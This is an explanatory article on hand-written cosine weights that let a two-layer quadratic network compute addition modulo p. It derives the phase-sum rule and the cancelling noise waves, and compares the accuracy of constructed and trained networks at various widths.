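# Hand-written cosine weights for modular addition in two-layer networks, and how closely trained networks match them

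## What is the task, and what network is asked to solve it?

A small neural network can add two numbers modulo p without any training if someone sets its weights to suitable cosine waves. Networks that learn the same task from examples end up with weights of much the same shape. The physicist Andrey Gromov gave the formulas in *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023). A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them step by step until the outputs match a set of examples. Trained weights are usually hard to interpret, but modular addition is one of the few tasks where a person can write down a full solution and compare it with a learned one.

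### Adding on a clock

Modular addition means adding a and b and keeping the remainder after division by p, the modulus. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) explains it with a clock face, on which five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock because 13 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 12. All the sums fit in a table of p rows and p columns, in which each row repeats the one above it, shifted by one place. For p = 97, the table has 9,409 entries. An experimenter trains the network on some of them and tests it on the rest.

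A network that fits the training sums need not get the withheld sums right. There are p to the power p² ways to fill in such a table, and nearly all of them have no pattern. Yuxi Liu reproduced Gromov's experiments in *Grokking Modular Arithmetics* (2023) and also trained a network on a table filled in at random. The network memorised the training entries but got no better at the others, and its weights looked like noise. High accuracy on withheld sums therefore means that the weights have captured some of the table's structure.

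The network receives each integer as a one-hot vector, a list of p numbers that are all 0 except for a 1 at the integer's position. The input is the vector for a followed by the vector for b, so it has length 2p. The output has length p and holds one score, or logit, for each candidate answer c. The candidate with the highest score is the prediction. For p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4, the input is a list of 14 numbers with a 1 at positions 5 and 11 (counting from 0), and the network is right if its largest output is at position 2.

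This encoding leaves out the order of the numbers and the distances between them. As one-hot vectors, 3 and 4 are no closer together than 3 and 90, so any wave found in the weights comes from the pattern of the table. The encoding also means, as Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) point out in *Grokking*, that for a prime p, multiplying non-zero numbers modulo p is the same task as adding modulo p − 1, up to a renaming of the symbols. Modulo 7, for instance, every non-zero number is a power of 3, and multiplying two powers adds their exponents.

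### A network that looks up, adds and squares

Gromov's network is a two-layer MLP, meaning that it has one hidden layer between input and output. With x for the input list, the whole network is

f = W₂ · (W₁ · x)²

where W₁ is a grid of input weights with N rows and 2p columns, the square acts on each of the N resulting numbers separately, and W₂ is a grid of output weights with p rows and N columns. N is the width, the number of hidden neurons. The squaring step is the activation function, in this case a quadratic activation. There are no biases (constants added to a neuron's input), so the weights number 2Np + Np = 3Np. At p = 97 and N = 256 that makes 74,496. Gromov also divides the output by constants that depend on p and N, which does not change which score is highest.

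Multiplying a grid of weights by a one-hot vector picks out one column and ignores the rest. The input layer therefore does no arithmetic on a and b beyond looking up one table entry for each and adding the two. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* makes this visible in its notation: *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) splits W₁ into two blocks, one for a and one for b. Each neuron then amounts to three lists of p numbers: u for the first input, v for the second and w for the output. Neuron i adds

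wᵢ(c) · (uᵢ(a) + vᵢ(b))²

to the score of candidate c, and the score is the total over all N neurons. Since the lists are lookup tables, they can hold any p numbers whatever. Nanda and Lieberum (2022), in *A mechanistic interpretability analysis of grokking*, note that this makes a cosine no harder to store than anything else. The network never has to compute one.

The square makes the task solvable because it expands to u(a)² + v(b)² + 2·u(a)·v(b), and the last term mixes the two inputs. Without that term, the score of c would be the sum of one number that depends on a and c and another that depends on b and c. When one input is fixed and the other varies, the correct answer a + b takes each of the p possible values exactly once. Its average score over the whole table would therefore be the mean of all the numbers of the first kind plus the mean of all those of the second. The wrong answer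 a + b + 1 would have the same average, so the correct answer could not score higher than it on every pair, regardless of the network's width or how long it was trained.

Some later experiments use a slightly different network. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a single lookup table for both inputs because a + b = b + a, which leaves two lists per neuron instead of three. Pearce and colleagues do the same. Many experiments also replace the square with ReLU, an activation that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. The algebra is simplest for the square, and Gromov's exact results are for that case.

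### Waves on p points

A wave on p points is a list whose entry at position j is

A · cos(2πkj/p + φ), for j = 0, 1, …, p − 1.

The amplitude A sets the wave's height, and the frequency k is the number of full waves that fit into the list. The phase φ, an angle, shifts the wave sideways. With p = 7, k = 2, A = 1 and φ = 0, the list is 1, −0.22, −0.90, 0.62, 0.62, −0.90, −0.22. After the seventh entry the list starts again at 1, so the wave wraps around as the clock does.

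On a finite set of points, different frequencies can give the same values. For p = 7, the waves with k = 5 and k = 2 match at all seven points when both have phase 0, because at whole-number positions their angles add up to a whole number of turns. We therefore count k and p − k as one frequency (swapping them flips the sign of any non-zero phase). When p is odd, this leaves (p − 1)/2 distinct non-zero frequencies: 3 for p = 7, 48 for p = 97 and 56 for p = 113. An even p also has k = p/2, whose wave with phase 0 alternates between 1 and −1.

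The discrete Fourier transform (DFT) rewrites any list of p numbers as a constant plus one of these waves at each non-zero frequency. For odd p, the constant and the (p − 1)/2 pairs of amplitude and phase make p numbers, as many as the list holds. For the wave at frequency k, multiplying the list entry by entry with cos(2πkj/p), adding up the products and multiplying by 2/p gives a number C. Doing the same with the sine gives S. The amplitude is √(C² + S²), and the phase is the angle whose cosine and sine are C and −S, each divided by the amplitude. Waves at other frequencies don't affect C or S, because the products of their entries with this cosine and sine sum to zero. Every list has a DFT, so having one is no evidence of order in a neuron's weights, but it would be surprising to find nearly all of a list's amplitude at a single frequency.

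One more fact about these waves carries most of the weight in the construction. Take a cosine with phase 0 at every frequency from 0 to p − 1 and evaluate all of them at the same whole number s. Their sum is

cos(0) + cos(2πs/p) + cos(2π·2s/p) + … + cos(2π(p − 1)s/p),

which equals p if s is a multiple of p and 0 otherwise. The first case is clear, as every cosine is then 1. For the second, draw each term as an arrow of length 1 from the centre of a circle, at the angle inside the cosine. Turning the whole picture by 2πs/p moves each arrow onto the next and the last onto the first, so the picture looks the same as before. Their sum must also be unchanged by the turn, and the only arrow that a partial turn leaves unchanged has length zero.

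Dropping the constant term and keeping one copy of each frequency gives half of this spike, lowered by one half. For p = 7:

| s | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 6 | 0.6235 | −0.2225 | −0.9010 | −0.5 |
| 2 or 5 | −0.2225 | −0.9010 | 0.6235 | −0.5 |
| 3 or 4 | −0.9010 | 0.6235 | −0.2225 | −0.5 |

At nonzero values, the same three numbers appear in a different order, so their sum is always −0.5. This offset doesn't change the network's answer, because it lowers every candidate's score by the same amount. The formula for a network's output in He et al. has the same kind of constant offset.

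When s = a + b − c, the spike is at the one candidate c that equals a + b modulo p, and all the wrong candidates get the same lower value. A network that computed cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) at every frequency k and added up the results would solve the task.

For a prime p, a single frequency would be enough in principle, since its cosine reaches 1 only at the correct answer. At p = 113, however, the best wrong candidate scores about 0.9985, so a small error anywhere in the network would reverse the two. With all 56 frequencies, the gap between the correct answer and the best wrong one is 56.5, or about 1 per frequency.

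### Grokking, and circles in trained networks

Researchers became interested in these tables because of grokking, a puzzling sudden rise in accuracy on unseen examples long after a network has fitted its training examples. Power and colleagues reported it in small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, trained to fill in tables of operations such as addition and division modulo 97. In their best-known run, a network trained on half of the division table got that half almost perfectly right in under 1,000 steps. It hardly generalised before 100,000 steps and took close to a million to reach the same accuracy on the other half. With more training data, the accuracy curves for training and unseen examples stayed closer together. Power and colleagues also plotted the output weights of a network trained on modular addition in two dimensions and found the numbers arranged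 in a ring, an early hint of structure in the weights. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, then found that similar structure appears in a transformer's input weights at about the time it begins to generalise.

Pearce and colleagues found that grokking disappears when the model size, the amount of data or the weight decay (a steady pull of all weights towards zero) is wrong. Their 24-neuron ReLU network did not generalise at all until they wrote one of its weight grids as a product of two. The network in Swaroop's *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026), which had 256 neurons and separate tables for a and b, generalised without this change. The cause of the delay in generalisation is still disputed, and *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) reviews several rival accounts and finds no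 unified one. The cosine construction does not settle the dispute, because it describes the weights at the end of training and not how they got there.

Nanda and Lieberum worked out what the ring was for in August 2022, by reverse-engineering a trained transformer. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives a fuller account. Its main network was trained on 30% of the addition table for p = 113. The input weights placed each number a on circles, as the cosine and sine of 2πka/p, and the network relied almost entirely on five frequencies k, which were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Later layers multiplied these waves together to get the cosine and sine of 2πk(a + b)/p, which is equivalent to adding two rotations. For each possible answer c, the output weights rotated the result back by c to get cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), then summed over the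 five frequencies. The waves reinforce each other at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

The evidence for this reading is strong. A weighted sum of those five cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the real scores with that sum, the test loss (the measure of error) fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the part of the scores that the sum left out was slightly harmful. Deleting any one of the five frequencies made the loss much worse. They also found that the waves grew gradually between about epochs 1,400 and 9,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), while test loss stayed flat. The sudden improvement on test data came afterwards, as weight decay removed the memorised answers.

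This analysis still described trained weights, in a network with more parts than the task seems to need. The transformer multiplies its waves using both attention (the mechanism that moves information between input positions) and ReLU neurons, and Nanda and Lieberum called the details highly convoluted. A neuron that squares the sum of its two inputs produces their product directly, as one term of the square. That raised the question of whether someone could write down the weights without training, for a network made only of lookup tables, a square and a weighted sum.

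## Which weights are written down, and why do they add?

Gromov gives each hidden neuron one frequency k and fills its three lists with cosines at that frequency:

u(a) = cos(2πka/p + φ_a)

v(b) = cos(2πkb/p + φ_b)

w(c) = cos(2πkc/p + φ_c)

The phases must obey one condition, the phase-sum rule:

φ_c = φ_a + φ_b

Gromov writes the output list with minus signs, as cos(−2πkc/p − φ_c). This is the same list, because a cosine doesn't change when its angle changes sign.

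### What is fixed and what is free

A neuron's three lists must share a frequency, and all the waves in the network have the same amplitude. The two input phases, φ_a and φ_b, can take any values. Gromov draws them independently and uniformly from the full circle for every neuron, and the rule then determines φ_c.

The frequencies have to cover the whole range evenly. Gromov uses each neuron's number as its frequency, so neuron 1 has k = 1, neuron 2 has k = 2, and so on. The frequencies repeat after p neurons, with new phases. In a network with 500 neurons and p = 97, each k from 0 to 96 appears five or six times. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, shuffle the frequencies among the neurons. This doesn't change the score, which is a sum over all the neurons. Neurons with k = 0 have constant lists and add the same amount to every candidate, so they don't affect the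 prediction.

With 256 neurons and p = 97, these few lines determine all 74,496 weights from 512 random angles.

Suppose a neuron's first input wave peaks at position a₀ and its second at b₀ (the peaks can fall between whole numbers). Under the phase-sum rule, its output wave peaks at a₀ + b₀. The neuron responds most strongly to the pair a₀, b₀, and it raises the score of the right answer for that pair the most. The squared sum is just as large when both input waves are at their lowest, half a wave away from a₀ and b₀. These two shifts add up to a whole wave, so the output wave peaks at the right answer in this case too.

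There is also a theoretical reason to expect this form. A network's margin is the smallest gap between the correct score and the best wrong score over all pairs. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) prove in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* that if a network with the squaring activation has at least 4(p − 1) neurons (384 for p = 97) and the largest margin possible for a fixed overall weight size, each of its neurons carries a single frequency. As *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* restates the theorem, the phases of each neuron must also obey the sum rule. The converse doesn't hold, because random phases can obey the rule in every neuron and still leave errors that reduce the margin.

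### From one product to nine waves

Write A, B and C for the three angles 2πka/p + φ_a, 2πkb/p + φ_b and 2πkc/p + φ_c. One neuron then adds

(cos A + cos B)² · cos C

to the score of candidate c. Multiplying out the square gives

cos²A + cos²B + 2·cos A·cos B.

Two school identities turn the squares and the product into plain cosines. The first is cos²A = ½ + ½·cos 2A, and the second is 2·cos A·cos B = cos(A + B) + cos(A − B). The squared sum becomes

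1 + ½·cos 2A + ½·cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B).

The last step is to multiply by cos C. The constant 1 turns into cos C. Each of the other four terms splits in two, because cos X · cos C = ½·cos(X − C) + ½·cos(X + C). That makes nine waves:

| Wave | Amplitude | Leftover phase under the rule | Peak if the leftover phase were zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| cos(A + B − C) | 1/2 | 0 | c = a + b |
| cos(A + B + C) | 1/2 | 2φ_a + 2φ_b | c = −(a + b) |
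| cos(A − B − C) | 1/2 | −2φ_b | c = a − b |
| cos(A − B + C) | 1/2 | 2φ_a | c = b − a |
| cos(2A − C) | 1/4 | φ_a − φ_b | c = 2a |
| cos(2A + C) | 1/4 | 3φ_a + φ_b | c = −2a |
| cos(2B − C) | 1/4 | φ_b − φ_a | c = 2b |
| cos(2B + C) | 1/4 | φ_a + 3φ_b | c = −2b |
| cos C | 1 | φ_a + φ_b | c = 0 |

The positions in the last column are modulo p. The amplitudes add up to 4 because (cos A + cos B)² · cos C equals 4 when all three cosines are 1.

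The leftover phase is what remains of φ_a and φ_b in a wave's angle once φ_a + φ_b replaces φ_c. Only cos(A + B − C) loses its phase altogether. This is the signal wave, and it is the same for every neuron with frequency k:

½ · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The sum of these waves over all frequencies from 0 to p − 1 is the spike from the previous section. With N neurons spread evenly over the frequencies, the signal waves add up to N/2 at c = a + b modulo p and to zero at every other candidate. If N isn't a multiple of p, some frequencies have one more neuron than others, and the sum differs slightly from these values.

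The other eight are noise waves. Their leftover phases differ from neuron to neuron, so at any candidate some neurons add to the score and others subtract from it. Each leftover phase is a non-zero whole-number combination of two independent uniform angles, so it is also uniform, and each noise wave averages to exactly zero. In a real network the cancellation is only approximate, but the error shrinks relative to the signal as the width grows. Gromov's plots show traces of this error. For the score of answer 6 at p = 97, the Fourier plot has a strong peak for a + b = 6 and faint ones for 2a = 6, 2b = 6 and a − b = 6, which all appear in the table.

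### What the phases have to do

The phases have to obey the rule within each neuron and also vary between neurons. If every phase in the network is zero, the rule holds, since 0 = 0 + 0, but candidate 0 gets the highest score whatever a and b are. This is because each neuron has its highest output weight at c = 0, and the square it multiplies is never negative. In the table, the noise wave cos C has twice the amplitude of the signal wave, so it outweighs the signal unless differing phases make it cancel across neurons.

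Keeping φ_a and φ_b separate also matters. He and colleagues use the same list for both inputs, which forces φ_a = φ_b, and the rule becomes φ_c = 2φ_a. Two of the leftover phases in the table, φ_a − φ_b and φ_b − φ_a, are then zero. The waves cos(2A − C) and cos(2B − C) therefore add up across neurons, as the signal wave does, and produce false spikes at c = 2a and c = 2b. He and colleagues find these two spikes in their formula for the output, at half the height of the true one. The network still answers correctly, but with a smaller gap than if the false spikes cancelled.

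Gromov calls φ_c = φ_a + φ_b the simplest choice, but others also work. If φ_a + φ_b − φ_c were the same non-zero angle δ in every neuron, and the frequencies still ran evenly from 0 to p − 1, the spike would stay in place and its height would be multiplied by cos δ. An offset of 60 degrees would halve the height, and one of 90 degrees would remove the spike. If the offset varied at random from neuron to neuron, the signal wave would cancel like the other eight, leaving no spike.

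If the rule is instead φ_c = φ_a − φ_b, the phase cancels in the wave cos(A − B − C), and the spike moves to c = a − b. The input weights can stay the same, so the output phases alone determine whether the network adds or subtracts.

### Why the network needs the square

The signal wave comes from the cross term 2·cos A·cos B. As the previous section showed, no choice of weights can solve the task without a term that mixes the two inputs. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) prove that linear networks cannot solve the task for any finite group (a set with an operation that can be undone, such as addition modulo p) and any number of inputs. They split each neuron's output into the product of all the inputs and a remainder, and find that the product supplies the useful signal while other neurons have to cancel the remainder.

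He and colleagues tested which activations supply the cross term by training a ReLU network at p = 23, then replacing the activation without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the square, the absolute value, and the fourth and eighth powers. It fell to 4.1% with no activation and to 3.6% with the cube, where guessing would give 4.3%. The cube is non-linear, so non-linearity alone is not sufficient. Expanding (cos A + cos B)³ gives only waves such as cos(2A + B), cos 3A and cos A, in which A and B together appear an odd number of times. The signal needs cos(A + B), in which they appear twice, and among whole-number powers only the even ones produce it.

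ReLU qualifies because it is half of x + |x|, and the absolute value is an even function. Gromov found by experiment, but did not prove, that his weights also solve the task with ReLU and several other activations at greater widths. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves a result for ReLU when p is an odd prime. With cosine weights and random phases that obey the sum rule, the probability of a correct prediction tends to 1 as the width grows. The proof uses the average contribution of one neuron over all choices of phases. For the square, this average is the signal wave, 0.5 · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). For ReLU, it is the same cosine with a smaller coefficient, 4/(3π²), or about 0.135.

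### One neuron by hand

If p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, the sum is 8, so the correct answer is 8 mod 7 = 1. A neuron with k = 2, φ_a = 30° and φ_b = 120° has φ_c = 30° + 120° = 150°. For this neuron, one step along a list turns the angle by 2 · 360°/7, or about 102.9°.

The input lists give u(3) = cos(338.6°) = 0.931 and v(5) = cos(274.3°) = 0.075. Their sum is 1.006, and its square is 1.011. The neuron multiplies this number by its output list and adds the result to the seven scores:

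| Candidate c | Output weight w(c) | Score from this neuron | Signal wave | Eight noise waves together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.866 | −0.876 | −0.111 | −0.764 |
| 1 (correct) | −0.295 | −0.298 | 0.500 | −0.798 |
| 2 | 0.997 | 1.008 | −0.111 | 1.120 |
| 3 | −0.149 | −0.151 | −0.450 | 0.300 |
| 4 | −0.931 | −0.941 | 0.312 | −1.253 |
| 5 | 0.563 | 0.570 | 0.312 | 0.258 |
| 6 | 0.680 | 0.688 | −0.450 | 1.138 |

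The signal wave always peaks at the correct answer, but here the noise waves outweigh it, so the neuron on its own would predict 2, with the correct answer in fifth place.

Better phases would not fix this neuron. The inputs affect its output only through the squared sum, which is the same for all seven candidates and never negative. Changing the pair (a, b) therefore scales all seven scores together and leaves the candidates in the same order, so the neuron predicts 2 for every pair on which it is active. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, makes the same observation for a single ReLU neuron, which cannot get the whole table right however it is trained. Each answer occurs p times among the p² pairs, so a fixed prediction is right for one pair in p.

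The signal wave in the table moves with a and b, but a single neuron's total score keeps a fixed shape because the noise waves also move and exactly cancel the signal's movement. Only a sum over neurons with different output phases can move the peak. The squares weight the output waves differently for each pair, which moves the peak of the weighted sum.

With one neuron for each of the three non-zero frequencies, the signal waves add up to 1.5 at the correct answer and to −0.25 at each of the other six answers. The noise in the table above ranges from −1.25 to 1.14 for a single neuron, so three neurons with random phases can easily get the answer wrong. With more neurons at the same three frequencies, the signal grows in proportion to the number of neurons, while the noise grows more slowly.

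### Three waves instead of nine

Most of the nine waves come from the use of real numbers. In an appendix, Gromov gives a version with complex weights that produces only three. A complex number of the form e^(iθ) can be drawn as an arrow of length 1 at the angle θ, and multiplying two such arrows adds their angles. The input weights are e^(iA) and e^(iB), and the output weight is e^(−iC), with the same angles and the same phase-sum rule as before. One neuron then contributes

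(e^(iA) + e^(iB))² · e^(−iC) = 2·e^(i(A + B − C)) + e^(i(2A − C)) + e^(i(2B − C)).

The first term has no leftover phase, and over all frequencies it adds up to a spike at c = a + b. The other two keep the phases φ_a − φ_b and φ_b − φ_a and cancel across neurons. (Gromov's appendix prints the squared terms with a single φ_a or φ_b where squaring gives 2φ_a or 2φ_b, which makes no difference to the argument.)

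A cosine is the average of two arrows at angles A and −A. Real weights therefore bring in every combination of signs, such as A − B + C and 2A + C, and each combination adds a noise wave. The signal has half of the total amplitude in the complex version (2 out of 4), compared with an eighth in the real version (½ out of 4).

The complex form also shows what the network has in common with the transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed, whose rotations Morwani and colleagues write as a product of such arrows. Multiplying the two input arrows directly would require no cancellation, but Gromov's neuron has to get the product from a square, which also produces the two extra terms.

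### How large the weights should be

If the cosines have the same amplitude in every neuron, its size doesn't change which score is highest, but it does affect the loss. Gromov trains with the mean squared error, which compares the p scores with a one-hot vector that has a 1 at the correct answer. In his network, which divides the output by 2pN, cosines of amplitude 1 produce a spike of height 1/(4p), or about 0.0026 for p = 97. The weights have to be larger for the loss to get near zero.

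Doshi and colleagues drop the division and put the scaling into the weights. Every cosine gets the same amplitude, call it M. A neuron's contribution contains one output weight and the square of two input weights, so it is proportional to M³. The signal waves then add up to M³ · N/2 at the correct answer. For this to equal 1, M³ must be 2/N, which gives

M = (2/N)^(1/3).

For N = 500 the amplitude is about 0.159. The network's output becomes

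(1/N) · Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) + noise,

where the sum runs over all N neurons. Apart from the noise, this is the one-hot vector for the correct answer.

The weight formula in *To Grok or Not to Grok* has the exponent −1/3, which must be a misprint, because the derivation in its appendix starts with the factor 2/N. With the printed exponent and 500 neurons, the amplitude would be 6.3 and the spike would be 62,500 high. The predictions would not change, but the squared error would be enormous. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) gives a general formula that confirms the positive sign. For a sum of S numbers and the activation x^S, the amplitude is (2^S/(N · S!))^(1/(S + 1)), which is (2/N)^(1/3) when S = 2. The factor S!/2^S is the share of the signal wave in the expanded product, which is ½ for two numbers.

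### Other tables with the same weights

The derivation doesn't use the order of the inputs, so the same weights solve any task of the form f₁(a) + f₂(b) modulo p once the input lists are relabelled. The first list becomes cos(2πk·f₁(a)/p + φ_a), the second becomes cos(2πk·f₂(b)/p + φ_b), and the output list stays the same. The spike then appears at c = f₁(a) + f₂(b). For a² + b² modulo 97, Gromov's formula reaches 100% accuracy. The output can be relabelled too, if the function applied to the sum has an inverse. Squaring has none, since r and −r have the same square, so the formula for (a + b)² can store only one of the two roots for each answer. It is therefore right for 49 of the 97 possible sums, or 50.5%, and Gromov measured about 51%. He had no formula for multiplication in 2023. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* later supplied one by relabelling the non-zero numbers with their exponents,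 which turns multiplication into addition modulo p − 1, and giving zero a separate neuron.

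## How wide must the network be if the phases are random?

With random phases, Gromov's weights solve the task only approximately, because the noise waves don't fully cancel in any score at finite width. Gromov notes that adding neurons can bring the test loss arbitrarily close to zero. Reliable predictions require far fewer neurons than a near-zero loss does. At p = 97, with a couple of hundred neurons, the correct answer almost always has the highest score.

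The phases are drawn at random when the weights are set and then stay fixed, so a given network always makes the same mistakes on the same pairs. Drawing new phases changes the mistakes. The relevant measure is how many pairs a typical draw gets wrong at a given width.

### How the noise compares with the signal

Gromov argues that each sum of noise waves is much smaller than N, but does not calculate how much smaller. We can calculate this from the amplitudes of the nine waves alone.

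A cosine wave with amplitude h and a uniformly random phase averages zero, and its square averages h²/2. That average square is the wave's variance, and the square root of the variance is its typical size. Three of the noise waves have amplitude 1/2, four have amplitude 1/4, and cos C has amplitude 1. Their squared amplitudes add up to

3 · (1/4) + 4 · (1/16) + 1 = 2,

and half of this is 1. One neuron therefore adds noise of variance about 1 to every score. The wave cos C alone accounts for half of it.

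Variances add in this way only if the waves are uncorrelated, but cos(2A − C) and cos(2B − C) are correlated because their leftover phases, φ_a − φ_b and φ_b − φ_a, are the same angle with opposite signs. At the correct answer, C equals A + B up to whole turns, so both waves become cos(A − B). Together they form a single wave of amplitude 1/2 and variance 1/8, whereas two uncorrelated waves would have a total variance of 1/16. This raises the variance at the correct answer to 17/16. At a wrong answer, the two waves reinforce each other at some frequencies and oppose each other at others. When p is odd and the frequencies are evenly spread, the extra term averages out and the variance is 1.

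Different neurons have independent phases, so their averages and variances both add. With N neurons, the correct score is N/2 on average, and the noise in each score has variance N and typical size √N. The ratio of signal to noise is then

(N/2) / √N = √N/2,

which is 2 at N = 16, 4 at N = 64 and 8 at N = 256. Doubling the ratio takes four times as many neurons. (Using 17/16 instead of 1 lowers these figures by about 3%.)

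At p = 97, the correct answer must score higher than 96 wrong ones, each with its own noise. If the noise is normally distributed, the largest of 96 independent draws is typically about 2.5 times the size of an ordinary one, so a ratio of 2 would usually be too low. The signal reaches 2.5 times the noise at N = 25. The network should get most sums wrong below this width and most right somewhat above it.

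### Why more neurons add no new features

At p = 97, a network of 64 neurons built with Gromov's formula contains all 48 non-zero frequencies. Gromov points out that extra width only adds more copies of these frequencies with new random phases, so this solution gains no relevant features.

The copies help because they have new phases. Five neurons at one frequency have identical signal waves, which add up to five times the signal of one neuron. Their noise waves are shifted by different amounts and typically add up to only √5, or about 2.2, times the noise of one neuron. If all five had the same phases, the noise would also be five times as large, and the signal would not grow relative to it. He and colleagues describe the same effect in trained networks as majority voting, where each neuron's vote has a bias that depends on its frequency and phase, and the biases largely cancel in the total.

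The ratio √N/2 does not depend on p. A larger modulus adds more wrong answers to beat, but this makes little difference, because the largest of 996 normal draws is typically about 3.2 standard deviations, compared with 2.5 for 96 draws. A larger modulus also adds more frequencies, but a network can leave most of them out. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) consider the signal waves without noise, at randomly drawn frequencies. They prove that the number of frequencies needed for a clear gap between the correct answer and the wrong ones grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. According to their formula, six frequencies at p = 97 give at least a 90% chance that every wrong answer trails the correct one by at least a tenth of the correct score. Nine are enough for a modulus a hundred times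 larger. They do not determine how many neurons each frequency needs, which depends on the noise when the phases are random.

### Accuracy at each width

Swaroop built these networks in March 2026 for p = 97, drawing the phases at random 40 times at each width. The table compares the measured accuracy for the quadratic activation with a rough prediction, which assumes that the noise is normally distributed, is independent between candidates, and has the size derived above.

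| Width N | Signal over noise (√N/2) | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Standard deviation over 40 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.0 | 0.33 | 0.195 | 0.029 |
| 32 | 2.8 | 0.62 | 0.615 | 0.051 |
| 64 | 4.0 | 0.91 | 0.956 | 0.015 |
| 96 | 4.9 | 0.983 | 0.9965 | 0.0021 |
| 128 | 5.7 | 0.997 | 0.9997 | 0.0004 |
| 192 | 6.9 | 0.9999 | 1.0000 | 0.0000 |

An accuracy of 0.9997 means about three wrong sums in a table of 9,409. The accuracy of 1.0000 at N = 192 is rounded, so an occasional draw of phases could still produce a mistake. Mistakes are rare from N = 192 on, but random phases don't guarantee a perfect table at any width.

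The prediction is too optimistic at N = 16, at least partly because 16 neurons are too few to cover all the frequencies. Swaroop assigns frequencies to neurons in the order 0, 1, 2 and so on, so this network has only the lowest 16. Low-frequency waves change slowly from one candidate to the next, so the signal waves do not cancel at wrong answers close to the correct one. The candidate a + b + 1 gets about 85% of the signal that a + b gets. At larger widths the order of the frequencies stops mattering, and Swaroop reports the same results with frequencies drawn at random.

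From N = 64 upwards, the networks make fewer errors than predicted. At N = 128, the normal estimate implies about nine times as many errors as Swaroop measured. This is probably because the noise in the correct answer's score is skewed. Each neuron adds (cos A + cos B)² · cos(A + B) to that score, a quantity that lies between −1/2 and 4. A neuron can therefore raise the score much more than it can lower it, which makes very low totals rarer than under a normal distribution with the same variance.

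### Perfect accuracy with a large loss

Accuracy levels off at about 200 neurons, but the loss keeps falling as the network gets wider. If the amplitude is (2/N)^(1/3), as in the previous section, the spike has height 1 and the noise in each score has variance 4/N. The expected squared error, summed over all p scores, is therefore about 4p/N, which is 1.5 for p = 97 and N = 256.

A network that outputs 0 for every candidate has a squared error of exactly 1, since its only error is at the correct answer. The constructed network with perfect accuracy has a larger squared error. The noise in each score is typically only an eighth of the spike's height, but the squared noise adds up over 97 scores. Scaling down the output reduces the error to about 0.6 at best. Reaching an error of 0.01 with the original scaling would take nearly 39,000 neurons.

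Gromov trains with squared error, so training from these weights would keep changing them even though every prediction was already right. One way to lower the error without adding neurons is to choose phases that make the noise waves cancel better than random phases do.

### Trained networks need fewer neurons

Gromov compared the constructed networks with trained ones at a range of widths. The trained networks were trained on half of the addition table, using either plain gradient descent or AdamW, a variant that adapts its step sizes and includes weight decay. With both methods, they reached full test accuracy at a smaller width than the constructed networks did. Gromov's explanation is that training can adjust the phases of individual neurons so that the noise cancels better than it would by chance. Gromov notes that the curves change with the amount of data and the number of epochs, and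 that the networks trained by plain gradient descent had a longer run.

Swaroop's results show that trained networks are not always more accurate than constructed ones. Three networks with the quadratic activation and 256 neurons, trained on 30% of the table, reached an average accuracy of 0.996 on the withheld sums, while the construction is essentially perfect at that width. About 47% of the trained neurons had input weights near zero, which left around 136 in use, but even constructed networks with only 128 neurons scored 0.9997. The smaller training set and the strong weight decay may explain the difference from Gromov's result, but Swaroop did not vary them for this activation.

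### The same weights with ReLU

Gromov found by experiment in 2023 that the cosine weights also work with ReLU at greater widths. Networks with GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU, also reached 100% accuracy, but only at a very large width.

How much wider a network has to be with ReLU than with the square depends on the signal-to-noise ratio of a single neuron. A ReLU neuron's average contribution to the correct score is the coefficient from the previous section, 4/(3π²) ≈ 0.135. Without an activation, the contribution would be (cos A + cos B) cos C, whose square averages 1/2. The sum cos A + cos B is positive half of the time, and by symmetry its positive and negative values contribute equally to that average, so ReLU reduces it to 1/4. Subtracting 0.135² gives a variance of 0.232 and a ratio of 0.135/√0.232, or about 0.28, as Swaroop calculates. For the square, the ratio is 0.5/√(17/16),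 or about 0.49.

Since the ratio for a whole network grows with √N, ReLU needs (0.49/0.28)² times as many neurons, which is about three times. Swaroop's measurements agree well with this:

| Square: width | Square: accuracy | ReLU: width | ReLU: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.615 | 96 | 0.585 |
| 64 | 0.956 | 192 | 0.922 |
| 128 | 0.9997 | 384 | 0.9987 |

At N = 256, ReLU reaches 0.979. Square-wave input lists, which trained ReLU networks come close to, raise this slightly to 0.985.

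Much of ReLU's disadvantage comes from the x in ½(x + |x|), which contributes nothing useful. He and colleagues note that this linear term cancels when the phases are symmetrically spread. With random phases, it cancels only on average and adds 0.125 to each neuron's variance, more than half of the 0.232 total. With the absolute value alone, the ratio would be about 0.41, and the network would need to be only about 1.4 times as wide as with the square.

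Training reduces the required width for ReLU too. In Swaroop's experiments, three trained ReLU networks with 192 neurons all exceeded 0.99 accuracy, compared with 0.922 for the cosine construction. Trained networks with 128 neurons or fewer did not reach near-perfect accuracy.

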